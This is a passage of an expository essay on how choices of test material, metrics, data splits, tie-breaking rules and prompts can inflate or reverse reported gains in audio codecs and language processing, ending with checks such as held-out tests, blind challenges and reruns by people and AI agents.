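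This rule looks for disagreement between the codecs, not for difficulty. A recording that both codecs ruin equally is critical material in ITU's sense, but it has no chance of selection here. Choosing by disagreement usually leaves the better codec ahead and exaggerates its lead. Suppose the advantage $d$ of the new codec varies from recording to recording along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\tau$, and the authors keep only recordings where the codecs differ by more than $c$ points in either direction. The average advantage on the recordings they keep is

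$$\mu + \tau\,\frac{\phi(a)-\phi(b)}{1-\Phi(a)+1-\Phi(b)}, \qquad a=\frac{c-\mu}{\tau},\quad b=\frac{c+\mu}{\tau},$$

with $\phi$ and $\Phi$ as in the winner's-curse calculation for the bird filter. If the true average lead is 2 points, the spread is 10 and the cut-off is 15, the authors keep about 14% of the recordings, and the lead on those is about 7.5 points.

When the codecs are equally good, $\mu$ is zero and so is the expected lead on the selected recordings. But by chance, the average lead over twelve recordings chosen by this rule would typically differ from zero by almost 6 points, compared with about 3 points for twelve chosen at random.

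These numbers are only an illustration, and they overstate the effect because Mel loss predicts listeners' opinions imperfectly. The direction of the effect is still fairly clear. DACe's developers had trained it for tonal sounds, so its largest differences from DAC were likely to be on those sounds. Their test is good evidence that they fixed the fault they set out to fix, but much weaker evidence of how far DACe beats DAC on the audio people ordinarily listen to.

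### Typical files instead of hard ones: the Calgary and Canterbury corpora

Researchers in lossless compression, where the decoder restores every byte, settled on a shared set of test files called the Calgary corpus, which Ian Witten, Timothy Bell and John Cleary put together in 1987. It holds books, papers, program code, a scanned page and other files, and for years researchers were expected to test new compression programs on it.

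By the mid-1990s new compression programs were improving on the old results by small amounts. Ross Arnold and Timothy Bell worried that programmers were tuning their programs to these files and that the gains might not carry over to others. The files were also becoming out of date, since people had begun to compress different things as the internet grew. In *A corpus for the evaluation of lossless compression algorithms* (1997) they introduced a replacement, the Canterbury corpus. They gathered many candidate files of each type, ran existing compressors on them and kept the files with the most typical results.

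That is nearly the opposite of ITU's rule, but both make sense. Lossless programs are scored by file size, which can always be a little smaller, so an ordinary file is enough to tell two programs apart. Listening-test scores reach a maximum when nobody hears a difference, and good codecs come close to that maximum on ordinary recordings.

The new corpus did not prevent tuning, because developers become familiar with any fixed collection once they start working with it. It also has only eleven files, and a single spreadsheet accounts for over a third of the bytes. Many authors kept reporting Calgary results alongside or instead of results on the new corpus.

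*Quantizer Redundancy and Exact Index Recoding in a Frozen Neural Audio Codec* (Hemimy, 2026) presents a more compact way to store one neural codec's output without changing the sound. Hemimy picked 512 test files without looking at the model's output, so the initial choice could not favour his method. But he kept developing the storage format after seeing results on those files, so he describes the final saving of 25.9% over a general-purpose compressor as an outcome on known data. The saving was 26.3% on a separate set of 62 files, which he had used to choose between formats. The small difference suggests mild overfitting at most, though he had used both sets during development.

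### Metrics that stand in for listeners

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on programs that predict a listener's score. PESQ, from 2001, compares the decoded speech with the original. ViSQOL also compares the two, measuring how similar their frequency patterns are over time. NISQA, DNSMOS and UTMOS are neural networks that rate a recording without the original.

*Assessing Speech Quality Metrics for Evaluation of Neural Audio Codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 metrics with crowdsourced listeners' scores for 17 codec settings on 100 clean speech files. It measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The best metric, at 0.87, was a version of the neural network SCOREQ that also uses the original recording. UTMOS reached 0.82 and PESQ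 0.73.

Even with a correlation of 0.87, the typical error of a prediction is $\sqrt{1-0.87^2}$, or about half, of the spread in the listeners' own scores. PESQ gave nearly the same score to codecs that listeners had placed about 35 points apart. Scores from the metrics that work without the original audio flattened out among the best codecs, which researchers most need to tell apart.

How well the metrics agree with listeners also depends on the sounds. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) ran MUSHRA tests on six systems with 11 clean speech recordings and 11 that mixed speech with background sound. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the listeners' ratings.

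| Metric | Speech only | Speech with background sound |
|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| PESQ | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ViSQOL, speech version | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| DNSMOS | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| NISQA | 0.56 | 0.19 |

DNSMOS was a fair guide to listeners' ratings of speech alone but useless once there was background sound. PESQ, the oldest metric in the table, held up, although it had done noticeably worse in Mack's study. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla kept only 11 listeners for the speech test and 17 for the mixed one, so small differences between metrics mean little, but the drop for DNSMOS is large.

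Objective metrics can rank an individual pair of codecs in the opposite order from listeners. At 3 kbps, DAC scored slightly higher than HILCodec on ViSQOL (4.149 to 4.128 on a scale that ends at 5), but Ahn and colleagues' listeners rated HILCodec 22 points higher. In Coldenhoff and colleagues' tests at 16 kbps, Opus scored higher than EVS on ViSQOL (3.98 to 3.92) but lower on POLQA, the successor to PESQ (4.03 to 4.34). The listeners in their emotional-speech test usually preferred EVS. ViSQOL scores also differed clearly between LC3 and its relative LC3+, but listeners did not hear a difference. At this rate, LC3+ removes frequencies above 12 kHz and LC3 only those above 20 kHz, and ViSQOL may give the missing frequencies more weight than people do.

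One name can cover several metrics. Fréchet audio distance (FAD) feeds the original and the decoded sound through a neural network, which turns each into lists of numbers, and then compares the averages and the variation of those lists. Biswas and Villemoes computed it with eleven different networks and checked the results against one large MUSHRA test with 24 excerpts and 66 listeners. The correlation was 0.38 with the network from EnCodec and 0.85 with one that had learned from music and text descriptions. A paper that reports an improvement "in FAD" without naming the network has left out the main thing. (The 0.85 is itself the best of 22 combinations of network and distance on a single listening test, so it is probably somewhat too high.)

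Authors can choose their metric as freely as their recordings. If they compare two codecs of similar quality on a dozen metrics, they will often find a metric that favours the new codec.

### Tests on other people's sounds

The direct way to check whether a gain holds is to test the codecs on sounds their authors did not choose, and a few groups have done so. In Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test, Vocos, which rebuilds sound from the data EnCodec stores, scored significantly higher than EnCodec's own decoder on clean speech. With background sound, the two scored about the same, probably because Vocos had been trained mostly on clean speech.

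Released codecs differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of training data, so Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?*, trained three codecs of identical design. One was trained on English speech, one on speech in eight languages, and one on that speech plus AudioSet, a large collection of music, animal calls and everyday noises. The English codec did best on most of the nine measures for English, and also for Spanish and German, which it was not trained on. On other sounds it did worse, with a spectral error of 7.3 on a standard measure, compared with 5.5 for the codec whose training included AudioSet.

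So a gain on English speech may well carry over to a related language, but less well to non-speech sounds such as barking or drums. The study is limited because Spanish and German are close to English, the three training sets differed in size, and the non-speech test came from AudioSet, which helped the codec trained on it. The researchers also relied on metrics and ran no listening test.

Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, moved further from the usual material by running seven released codecs on African names, conversations in African-accented English and recordings in Nigerian languages. On the conversations, a speech recogniser got 17.3% of the words wrong before compression. Its error rate rose to between 28% and 30% after compression by DAC, and to 76% after compression by SemantiCodec at its lowest rate, 0.31 kbps. One setting of WavTokenizer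 ranked first on the conversations by NISQA but 28th by the recogniser's errors.

Their second test checked whether a program could still recognise the speaker, and the result depended on the program. For that WavTokenizer setting, the error rate was 16.1% with a modern neural program but 2.4% with an older method, which would have made the codec look safe.

Okocha and Grant did not run the same codecs and recogniser on a standard English collection, so it is hard to say how much of this damage is due to the choice of speech. The losses could be similar there. They also give two word error rates for DAC at 8 kbps on the conversations, 29.7% and 21.2%, next to the same 17.3% for uncompressed sound. They asked no human listeners, so their case against metrics like NISQA and UTMOS concerns what machines can recover from the sound, not how good it sounds. That may be why UTMOS looks poor in their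 study and good in Mack's.

Audio has no known equivalent of LIC-Audit, Fu and colleagues' check of published image codecs under common rules. The studies above each cover a handful of codecs and mostly use speech. They show that gains can shrink or vanish on new material, but not how often or by how much.

Such an audit would be harder than the one for images, because a computer can recalculate a BD-rate overnight, while a MUSHRA score requires new listeners. Some authors have made it easier. HILCodec's code and trained network are public, and the paper prints the score for each test recording, so others can see which sounds contributed most to the result. The excerpts in the DACe test, however, come from an internal collection. Newer listening tests also leave authors less freedom, for instance by using recordings from a blind challenge, as in Mack's study, or by declaring comparisons in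 advance, as in *LILAC* (2026).

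## Whether the score, split or prompt decides the winner in language processing

Audio metrics sometimes rank two codecs in the opposite order from listeners. Language researchers have the same worry about their scores, and also about how they split their data, set their constants and word their prompts. Someone who defends tuning on a shared test set can more easily accept a choice that moves every method's score by a similar amount than one that changes which method wins, because readers use results tables mainly to find the better method.

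### How BLEU depends on what counts as a word

BLEU, the main score for machine translation for about twenty years, counts the word sequences that a program's translation shares with a human one, the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the program's translation that also occur in the reference, $c$ the number of words in the program's translation and $r$ the number in the reference. Then

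$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The term $e^{1-r/c}$ penalises translations shorter than the reference. Without it, a program could score well by translating only the easy words. Researchers normally add up the counts over the whole test set before calculating the shares.

The scoring program has to split the text into words before it can count anything. This step, called tokenisation, can be done in many ways. For example, the program can keep "rich-text" as one word or split it into two, and it can treat a comma as a separate word or as part of the word before it.

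*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) contains an extreme example. Glosses are written labels for signs, and some end in an asterisk, such as `HAMBURG1*`. The usual tokenisation separates the asterisk from the label and counts it as a word, so asterisks in the translation match asterisks in the reference. The table shows the scores for one translated sentence with and without this separation.

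| | Usual tokenisation | Glosses left whole |
|---|---|---|
| Words in translation and reference | 11 and 16 | 7 and 10 |
| Matching single words | 7 of 11 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching pairs | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| Matching triples | 3 of 9 | 0 of 5 |
| Matching sequences of four | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| BLEU | 25.6 | 10.2 |

(The software replaces the zeros with small values, because a single zero would make the whole score zero.)

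On ordinary text the effect is smaller but still matters. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions from the 2017 contest at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, changing only how the translations and references were split into words. This moved the BLEU score by 0.5 to 1.8 points depending on the direction, and by about one point on average. From German to English, the score was 31.2 with a common outside tokeniser and 33.0 with the one built into WMT's scoring program.

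Post also tried replacing rare words in the reference with an "unknown word" marker, a mistake that is easy to make when the same script prepares training data and references. This raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4, because the markers in the program's output counted as matches for those in the reference. He presented this as a hypothetical, but Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, found a real case. One group had prepared its German references with a vocabulary that lacked German quotation marks, so the marks became unknown words and the scores rose. When Schmidt and colleagues rescored several earlier models, BLEU changed by up to 1.7 points depending on how the references were processed.

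Readers often can't tell which version of BLEU a paper used. Post checked seven influential papers and couldn't determine the configuration with certainty for four of them, including the paper that introduced the transformer. Even the name of a test set can be ambiguous, since the 2014 English–German set has one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004.

Post's remedy is a program called sacreBLEU. It downloads the test set and keeps the reference away from the user, who supplies only the finished translation as plain text. It then tokenises both texts in the same way as WMT and prints a short string that authors can include next to their score. The string records the test set, the tokenisation, the treatment of capital letters and the program's version. An early version of Post's own research scripts had processed the reference, which shifted his scores by half a point.

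Post scored a single system, so his experiment doesn't show whether tokenisation changes rankings. Most of the shift in scores should cancel out if one group scores all the systems in a table with the same program, but it doesn't when authors copy a rival's score from another paper.

### Copied scores and missing significance tests

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and recorded how each compared its systems. Almost all (98.8%) used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human judges. The share using only BLEU was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Researchers proposed at least 108 metrics over the decade to improve on BLEU, but 89% of them never appeared in a later translation paper at the conferences surveyed.

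Few papers before 2015 copied scores from earlier papers, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020, often without using sacreBLEU. The use of significance tests, which check whether a difference could easily be due to chance, peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Copying probably contributed to that fall, since the usual tests need both systems' translations, which a copied score doesn't include.

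Marie and colleagues also rescored a strong Japanese-to-English system from a team at Tohoku University and its partners. Its BLEU score was 25.5 with sacreBLEU on plain text, and 27.8 after they normalised the punctuation and used a more aggressive tokeniser. The top system by BLEU, NiuTrans, scored 26.6. A paper that copied the 27.8 and compared it with the 26.6 would reverse the order of the two systems, with no change to either translation.

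Researchers who copy scores from earlier papers often compare systems trained on different data. Marie and colleagues removed very long sentences from the training data of an English-to-German network, a routine step that papers seldom describe. Lowering the maximum length from 120 word fragments to 60 cut the same network's BLEU score from 30.9 to 26.6. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of papers claimed that one method was better than another although the data differed in some way. Thirty-eight papers (17.4%) had all five faults: they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, did not use sacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems with different data. Many of the conclusions in the surveyed papers may still be right even where the evidence was inadequate.

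Changing the metric can change the winner even when nobody copies anything. NiuTrans beat the Tohoku system by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant lead that most papers would present as clear progress. But the Tohoku system led 0.536 to 0.535 on chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, and the human judges also ranked it first. In Chinese-to-English translation, the system that came first on chrF and with the judges was only fourth on BLEU, though the top four were within 0.3 BLEU points of each other.

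Schmidt and colleagues compared a conventional translation model, which writes one word fragment at a time, with a faster kind that writes the whole sentence at once. From German to English, their BLEU scores were equal. The fast model did slightly better by a variant of chrF, and the conventional one by TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. Human judges preferred the conventional model. The differences on every measure except BLEU were statistically significant, so an author could have reported a tie or a win for either model by choosing the metric.

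### Later counts

Reporting has improved in some respects since 2020. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, counted practices in 345 translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU's share was again 98.8%. Just over half of the papers (183) mentioned sacreBLEU, which had only begun to spread when Marie and colleagues finished their survey. About 40 papers (12%) included significance tests, though Cavalin and colleagues describe this as a minimum.

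*Pearmut* (2026) checked 108 translation papers from three 2025 conferences for human evaluation. It was present in 26 papers (24%), needed but missing in 55 (51%), and unnecessary in the rest. About a third of the papers that needed human evaluation had it, even counting small-scale efforts. The sample excluded the WMT conference, whose papers sometimes rely on the judges of a shared contest.

Cavalin and colleagues also claim that computing BLEU over a whole test set, as is usual, makes it a much worse measure of translation quality. In their data from WMT 2023, whole-set BLEU had a correlation of only 0.43 with detailed human ratings, while the average of sentence-by-sentence BLEU scores reached 0.78. If this is right, many published rankings would change under a different averaging rule. But one of their own checks makes the result doubtful. They redrew each test set 1,000 times, computed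 whole-set BLEU each time and averaged the results. That average should be close to the whole-set score on the original data, but across systems its mean was 0.43, compared with 0.29 for the original score. They also found that whole-set BLEU was hardly more reliable with 100 sentences than with one. Both results would appear if their program had scored only the first sentence of each set, so the finding needs an independent check before anyone acts on it.

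Some researchers have moved from BLEU to COMET, a neural network that learns from human ratings to predict the quality of a translation. COMET agrees with people much better than BLEU does, but it also has hidden settings. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored the same translations with the same network under an old and a current version of the software. The English-to-Chinese score fell from 0.911 with the old version to 0.862 with the current one, while the English-to-German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837. The software version therefore affects scores copied from other papers, as tokenisation does.

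Numerical precision affected the rankings directly. To save time, some users store a network's values as 8-bit whole numbers, which are less precise. When Zouhar and colleagues did this with COMET, the average English-to-German score rose slightly, from 0.822 to 0.852. But COMET then ordered only 38.5% of pairs of systems as human judges had, which is worse than chance, compared with 88.5% at normal precision. Halving the precision from 32 to 16 bits did no harm. The standard software doesn't offer the 8-bit mode, so the problem probably affects few published results. Zouhar and colleagues released a tool, sacreCOMET, that prints the software and model settings for COMET, as sacreBLEU does for BLEU.

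### Standard and random splits

In many language tasks, researchers all use the same division of a dataset into training, validation and test parts, called the standard split. This makes scores comparable, but Gorman and Bedrick (2019) suspected that years of competition on one split had favoured systems that happen to suit it (*We need to talk about standard splits*).

In "We Need to Talk about Standard Splits" (2019), Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick studied part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. The standard test for English uses *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank. They selected nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each of which had claimed the best result to date, and got six to run. On the standard split they reproduced the published order, and every difference between two taggers was statistically significant. They then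 pooled the data, divided it at random 20 times and retrained the six taggers each time. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains most of the same articles with labels revised by a single expert.

The table compares each tagger with the next better one. The last two columns give the number of random splits, out of 20, on which the better tagger was significantly ahead.

| Taggers | Accuracy on the standard split | Penn Treebank, random splits | OntoNotes, random splits |
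|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, then Collins | 96.46%, 97.14% | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, then LAPOS | 97.14%, 97.22% | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, then Stanford | 97.22%, 97.35% | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, then NLP4J | 97.35%, 97.42% | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, then Flair | 97.42%, 97.74% | 20 | 20 |

The Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS was almost never significant on the random splits, and it trailed LAPOS on two of the Penn Treebank splits and 14 of the OntoNotes splits. The leads of LAPOS over Collins and of NLP4J over Stanford were smaller on the standard split, but they were significant on 20 and 19 of the random splits, even with the strict threshold Gorman and Bedrick used to allow for running 20 tests. The small size of Stanford's 0.13-point lead therefore probably doesn't explain why it disappeared, and the standard split does seem to favor the Stanford tagger.

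Flair stayed in first place, beating the runner-up on every random split of both datasets. The random splits changed the order only in the middle of the table, where one published "best result to date" turned out not to be an improvement.

Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, reanalysed the same six taggers, using 200 training runs per tagger on each dataset and a statistical model that estimates how likely two taggers are to be practically equal. They estimated an 82% probability that LAPOS and Stanford are practically equal, and an 80% probability that Flair is better than NLP4J. The high probability for LAPOS and Stanford was to be expected, because they counted a difference of less than about 0.2 points as practically equal, and Stanford's whole lead on the standard split was smaller than that. On words absent from the training data, however, Stanford had a 77% chance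 of beating LAPOS, so someone who tags texts full of unfamiliar names might still prefer Stanford.

Random splits have a weakness too. The taggers scored slightly higher on them than on the standard split, which Gorman and Bedrick explain with the word "asbestos". In the standard split, it occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set. A random split by sentence would scatter that article across the training and test sets, so a tagger could learn the word in training and then be tested on it. This is a mild form of leakage, like that from the nightingale recordings in the bird example.

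Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits, like standard ones, make systems look better than they will be on new text. They recommend using several independent test sets or, where these can't be collected, deliberately hard splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reviews the dispute and cites a later speech recognition experiment in which random splits showed a system's performance more fully than deliberately hard ones.

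The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gorman and Bedrick want to know which of two taggers is better, so it does little harm if random splits raise both scores. But those higher scores would overstate how well a tagger will do on new text, which is what Søgaard and colleagues want to know.

How much the split matters also depends on the tool. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) took three tools that find names of people, places and organisations, and trained them on ten random splits of one dataset. Two tools' scores varied by 1% to 1.5% between splits, while spaCy's varied by 4.2%. A paper that used only one split could make spaCy look noticeably better or worse than its average.

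### Development sets for languages with little data

Researchers sometimes simulate a language with few labelled examples by cutting down the training data of a larger dataset, but they often leave the validation set (also called the development set) at its original size. *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (Kann, Cho and Bowman, 2019) lists an experiment that trained a model on 100 examples and used 1,000 others to decide when to stop training. Anyone who really had 1,100 examples would train on most of them.

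Kann and colleagues measured the effect of this help on accuracy. They reran published models for three tasks and kept two versions from each training run, the one with the best score on the development set and the one from a stopping point fixed in advance. The fixed point was the average of the best stopping points for other languages. For example, if training for two other languages had gone best after 14 and 18 passes through the data, they kept the version after 16. The table gives the average accuracy on the test set.

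| Task | Languages or datasets | Stopped by development set | Stopped at a fixed point | Largest single difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing inflected forms of words | 103 | 51.3% | 50.0% | 18.0 points |
| Modernising old spelling | 10 | 74.9% | 74.2% | 2.4 points |
| Converting names between scripts | 5 | 21.8% | 22.3% | 1.3 points |

Choosing the stopping point with a development set changed the averages by at most 1.4 points compared with a fixed stopping point. This unrealistic help therefore did little harm to claims about many languages together, but it could matter a great deal for a single language. On Azeri, the version chosen by the development set got 64% of the inflected forms right, and the version from the fixed stopping point got 46%. For 23 of the 103 languages in the inflection task, the fixed stopping point was better.

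These differences are partly real, because the development set is separate from the test set. But users of a small language couldn't have found the better version. Kann and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of adding the development examples to the training data, which might have recovered some of the loss.

They studied one model per task, so they measured how much the scores changed, not whether the winner changed. They acknowledge that the standard practice may be good enough for comparing methods in equal settings. Their Azeri result suggests it would not be when one method keeps improving with longer training and another peaks early and then gets worse. A large development set helps only the second method, by showing when to stop training, and the order of the two could change without it.

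### The gzip classifier and its tie rule

In 2023 a very simple method appeared to beat BERT at sorting texts by topic. Jiang, Yang and colleagues presented it in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*. It needs no training and uses gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files. Two texts about football share words and phrases, so gzip stores them together more compactly than it stores a football story with a recipe. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

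$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

The method classifies a new text by finding the $k$ nearest training texts and taking the most common topic among them. Jiang and colleagues used $k=2$ and reported that the method beat BERT on all five collections unlike BERT's training data, four of them in languages with few resources.

With two neighbours, every disagreement is a tie, and the method needs a rule to break it, such as taking the nearer neighbour or tossing a coin. The published code instead counted an answer as right if either neighbour had the right topic. The following made-up example has five news stories.

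| Story's true topic | Nearest neighbour | Second neighbour | Right if the nearest decides | Right under the published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | Sport | Sport | Yes | Yes |
| Politics | Politics | Health | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Sport | Health | No | Yes |
| Sport | Politics | Sport | No | Yes |
| Politics | Health | Health | No | No |

The published rule gives 80% accuracy, letting the nearest neighbour decide gives 40%, and tossing a coin gives 50% on average. In general, the published rule exceeds the coin toss by half the share of texts for which exactly one neighbour is right. Here that share is 60%, so the gap is 30 points.

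The rule in effect allows two guesses per text, while BERT gets one. With two equally common topics, a program that picked its two neighbours at random would score 75%, while a single random guess would score 50%. With ten equally common topics, the scores would be 19% and 10%. The rule also biases the choice of $k$ towards 2. An answer counts as right whenever the nearest neighbour is right, so the score with two neighbours can never be lower than the score with one.

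Ken Schutte, a programmer, noticed the rule while reading the code and published a recalculation on his blog in July 2023. With ordinary tie-breaking, accuracy dropped on most of the collections he recomputed. On news stories in Kirundi, a language spoken in Burundi, the gzip method fell from first to last among the methods compared. He later found that one of the collections had the same texts in its training and test sets. This leakage would favour any method that looks for the most similar training text.

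So the scoring rule changed the winner on the paper's main claim. The method still performs respectably for one that needs no training, and the published code let an outsider find the problem within weeks.

### Prompts chosen with data that users would not have

In few-shot learning, a large language model can do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, so users don't have to collect thousands of labelled ones. But Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that many papers had used large held-out sets to choose the wording of the prompt and other settings. Kann and colleagues found the same inconsistency in work on small languages.

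Perez and colleagues tested two ways to choose a prompt using only the few examples researchers claim to need. One was cross-validation on those examples, and the other was to measure how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. Both did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing with a large held-out set. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated how well language models learn from a few examples.

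This finding is about the size of the scores. It affects the ranking when a paper compares a prompted model with a method that really used only a few examples, because only the prompted model benefits from the hidden data. The comparison is fairer between two prompted models that both had the held-out set.

A single model's score can depend heavily on the choice of prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting that doesn't affect meaning, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, accuracy on a task differed by up to 76 points between formats. This was the largest difference in the study, and the model dates from 2023, but the sensitivity remained in larger models and with more examples in the prompt.

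*Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project that gives every model the same fixed prompts. Replacing these with prompts from DSPy, the library that Zhang and colleagues also used, raised scores by about four points on average and changed the order of the models on three of the seven benchmarks. Prompts that asked the models to reason before answering made them less sensitive to other details of the wording. The order is safer when models are far apart, as the three maths models in the SIREN tests were. Those models kept the same order before and after tuning.

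It isn't obvious which prompts make a comparison fair. Using the same prompt for every model may favor one of them by accident, much as default settings suit some baselines. Tuning a prompt for each model avoids this but lets authors put more effort into their own model. Stoltz and colleagues mention prompt wording as one possible reason why the seven papers on reinforcement learning had such low "before" scores, along with limits on text length and software that misreads correct answers as wrong. Trying a new prompt takes a few minutes and leaves no trace in the finished paper, so readers are even less likely to learn how many prompts each model got than how many learning rates.

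## Which checks expose inflated gains, and what each one misses

A reader who doubts a gain such as the bird filter's 0.8 points can run checks that range from ten minutes of reading to a new listening test with thousands of ratings. Authors can inflate a gain in four ways. They can pick settings or seeds by test score, pick favourable datasets, tune the baseline too little, or use a scoring rule that suits their own method. Each check detects only some of these practices.

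### Tests that the authors could not see

The most direct check is to score a finished method on data its developers could not have used. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for school mathematics. Language models' scores had been rising on GSM8k, a public set of word problems, but some models might have seen the problems or close copies during training. The researchers had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that the two sets were similar in the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems people could solve. The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on the new set, while several of the strongest scored almost the same on both.

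A lower score on new problems can also mean that they are harder. Recht and his colleagues shifted ImageNet scores by about 14 points just by changing how they filtered photographs, so a drop is weak evidence of tuning. Differences between models are better evidence, because a harder test should lower the scores of all models of similar ability. On GSM1k, some families of models lost points at almost every size and others held steady. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems also tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The check can't distinguish a developer who tuned on GSM8k from one whose training text happened to contain it.

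A new test also starts to lose its value once researchers publish it. MathArena (2025) therefore tests language models on contest problems soon after each contest, and found strong signs that models had already seen problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and is designed so that anyone can rebuild it from each year's papers. A language model sorted 1,000 papers, and people checked only a pool of 200.

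In a blind challenge, the organisers choose the test data and withhold them until the end. *Low-Resource Audio Codec (LRAC)* (Wojcicki, Isik and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Cisco ran with university partners for speech codecs that need little computing power. According to Cisco's *Evaluation*, the teams developed their codecs on an open test set, using automatic metrics only as a guide. In the final phase they ran the codecs on withheld recordings and sent back the results, and listeners' scores alone decided the ranking. Fixed limits on bitrate, delay and computing power kept the entries comparable.

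This procedure deals with three of the four routes, since the organisers pick the recordings and the scoring rule, and teams have little time to tune on the final test. Each team also tunes its own codec, so no codec's result depends on how well a rival tuned it. But the procedure is expensive. Cisco's *2025 LRAC Challenge Results* (2025) lists 65 listening tests with about 186,720 ratings for 17 codecs, including the organisers' own baselines. The LILAC team paid its listeners $136.62 for 2,880 scored ratings of speech, and at that price the challenge's ratings would cost almost $9,000.

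Even here, some selection remains. The track for plain speech coding had 19 approved enrolments but only seven final entries, baselines included, so readers never see how the other teams' codecs would have done. The second track also required codecs to clean up noisy speech, and each track's winner finished outside the top three in the other. Authors can then choose which results to stress. *PhoenixCodec* (2025) presents an entry that did not come first overall, but its main results section highlights that the codec had the best quality score for noisy speech at 1 kbps and the best score on a test of telling rhyming words apart. Those scores come from a blind test and are presumably correct, but a codec that trails overall will often lead on one or two measures out of many.

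Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse, because every published score gives the next entrants a little information about the test data. Kaggle's private rankings slow this down. Mack and colleagues, several of whom helped organise the LRAC challenge, took the speech files for their comparison of metrics from its blind set. Developers who choose metrics by that comparison learn something about those recordings, so a second challenge would be safer with new ones.

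### Reruns by other people and by AI agents

Another check is to have someone else repeat the experiment. According to Jessica, in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a 2021 post on a statistics blog, volunteers attempted 95 papers in a 2018 challenge at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Only 32.7% of the reported attempts reproduced most of a paper's work. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). He counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and he succeeded more often when the original authors helped.

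Neither rate measures how many gains are inflated. An attempt to reproduce a result can fail because the paper leaves out a detail, or succeed even though the gain is false. Jessica cites the civil-war research in which Kapoor and Narayanan corrected leakage. They reproduced the ranking of the models in all four papers they reran, and nobody could have found the errors from the papers' text alone.

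AI agents have made reruns much cheaper. For each of the 100 papers in RECLAIM, the researchers chose in advance the cheapest experiment that supports the paper's main claim, the number to match, and how close the agent had to get. One target was 79.42% accuracy for an image classifier on a collection of satellite photographs. Four agents tried each paper once, and a separate language model graded the attempts by tracing every reported number to the run that produced it. The table shows how the best agent did, depending on what the authors had released. The second column is based on 687 conference papers that the team's software had classified. The remaining tenth of those papers had no experiments or needed data or code that outsiders could not get.

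| Released by the authors | Share of classified papers | Papers in the benchmark | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 13% | 33 | 15% |

When the rows are weighted by how common each kind of release is, the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would reproduce about 30% of such papers. That estimate covers only experiments that fit the benchmark's compute-time limit. An average run cost $12.21, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66.

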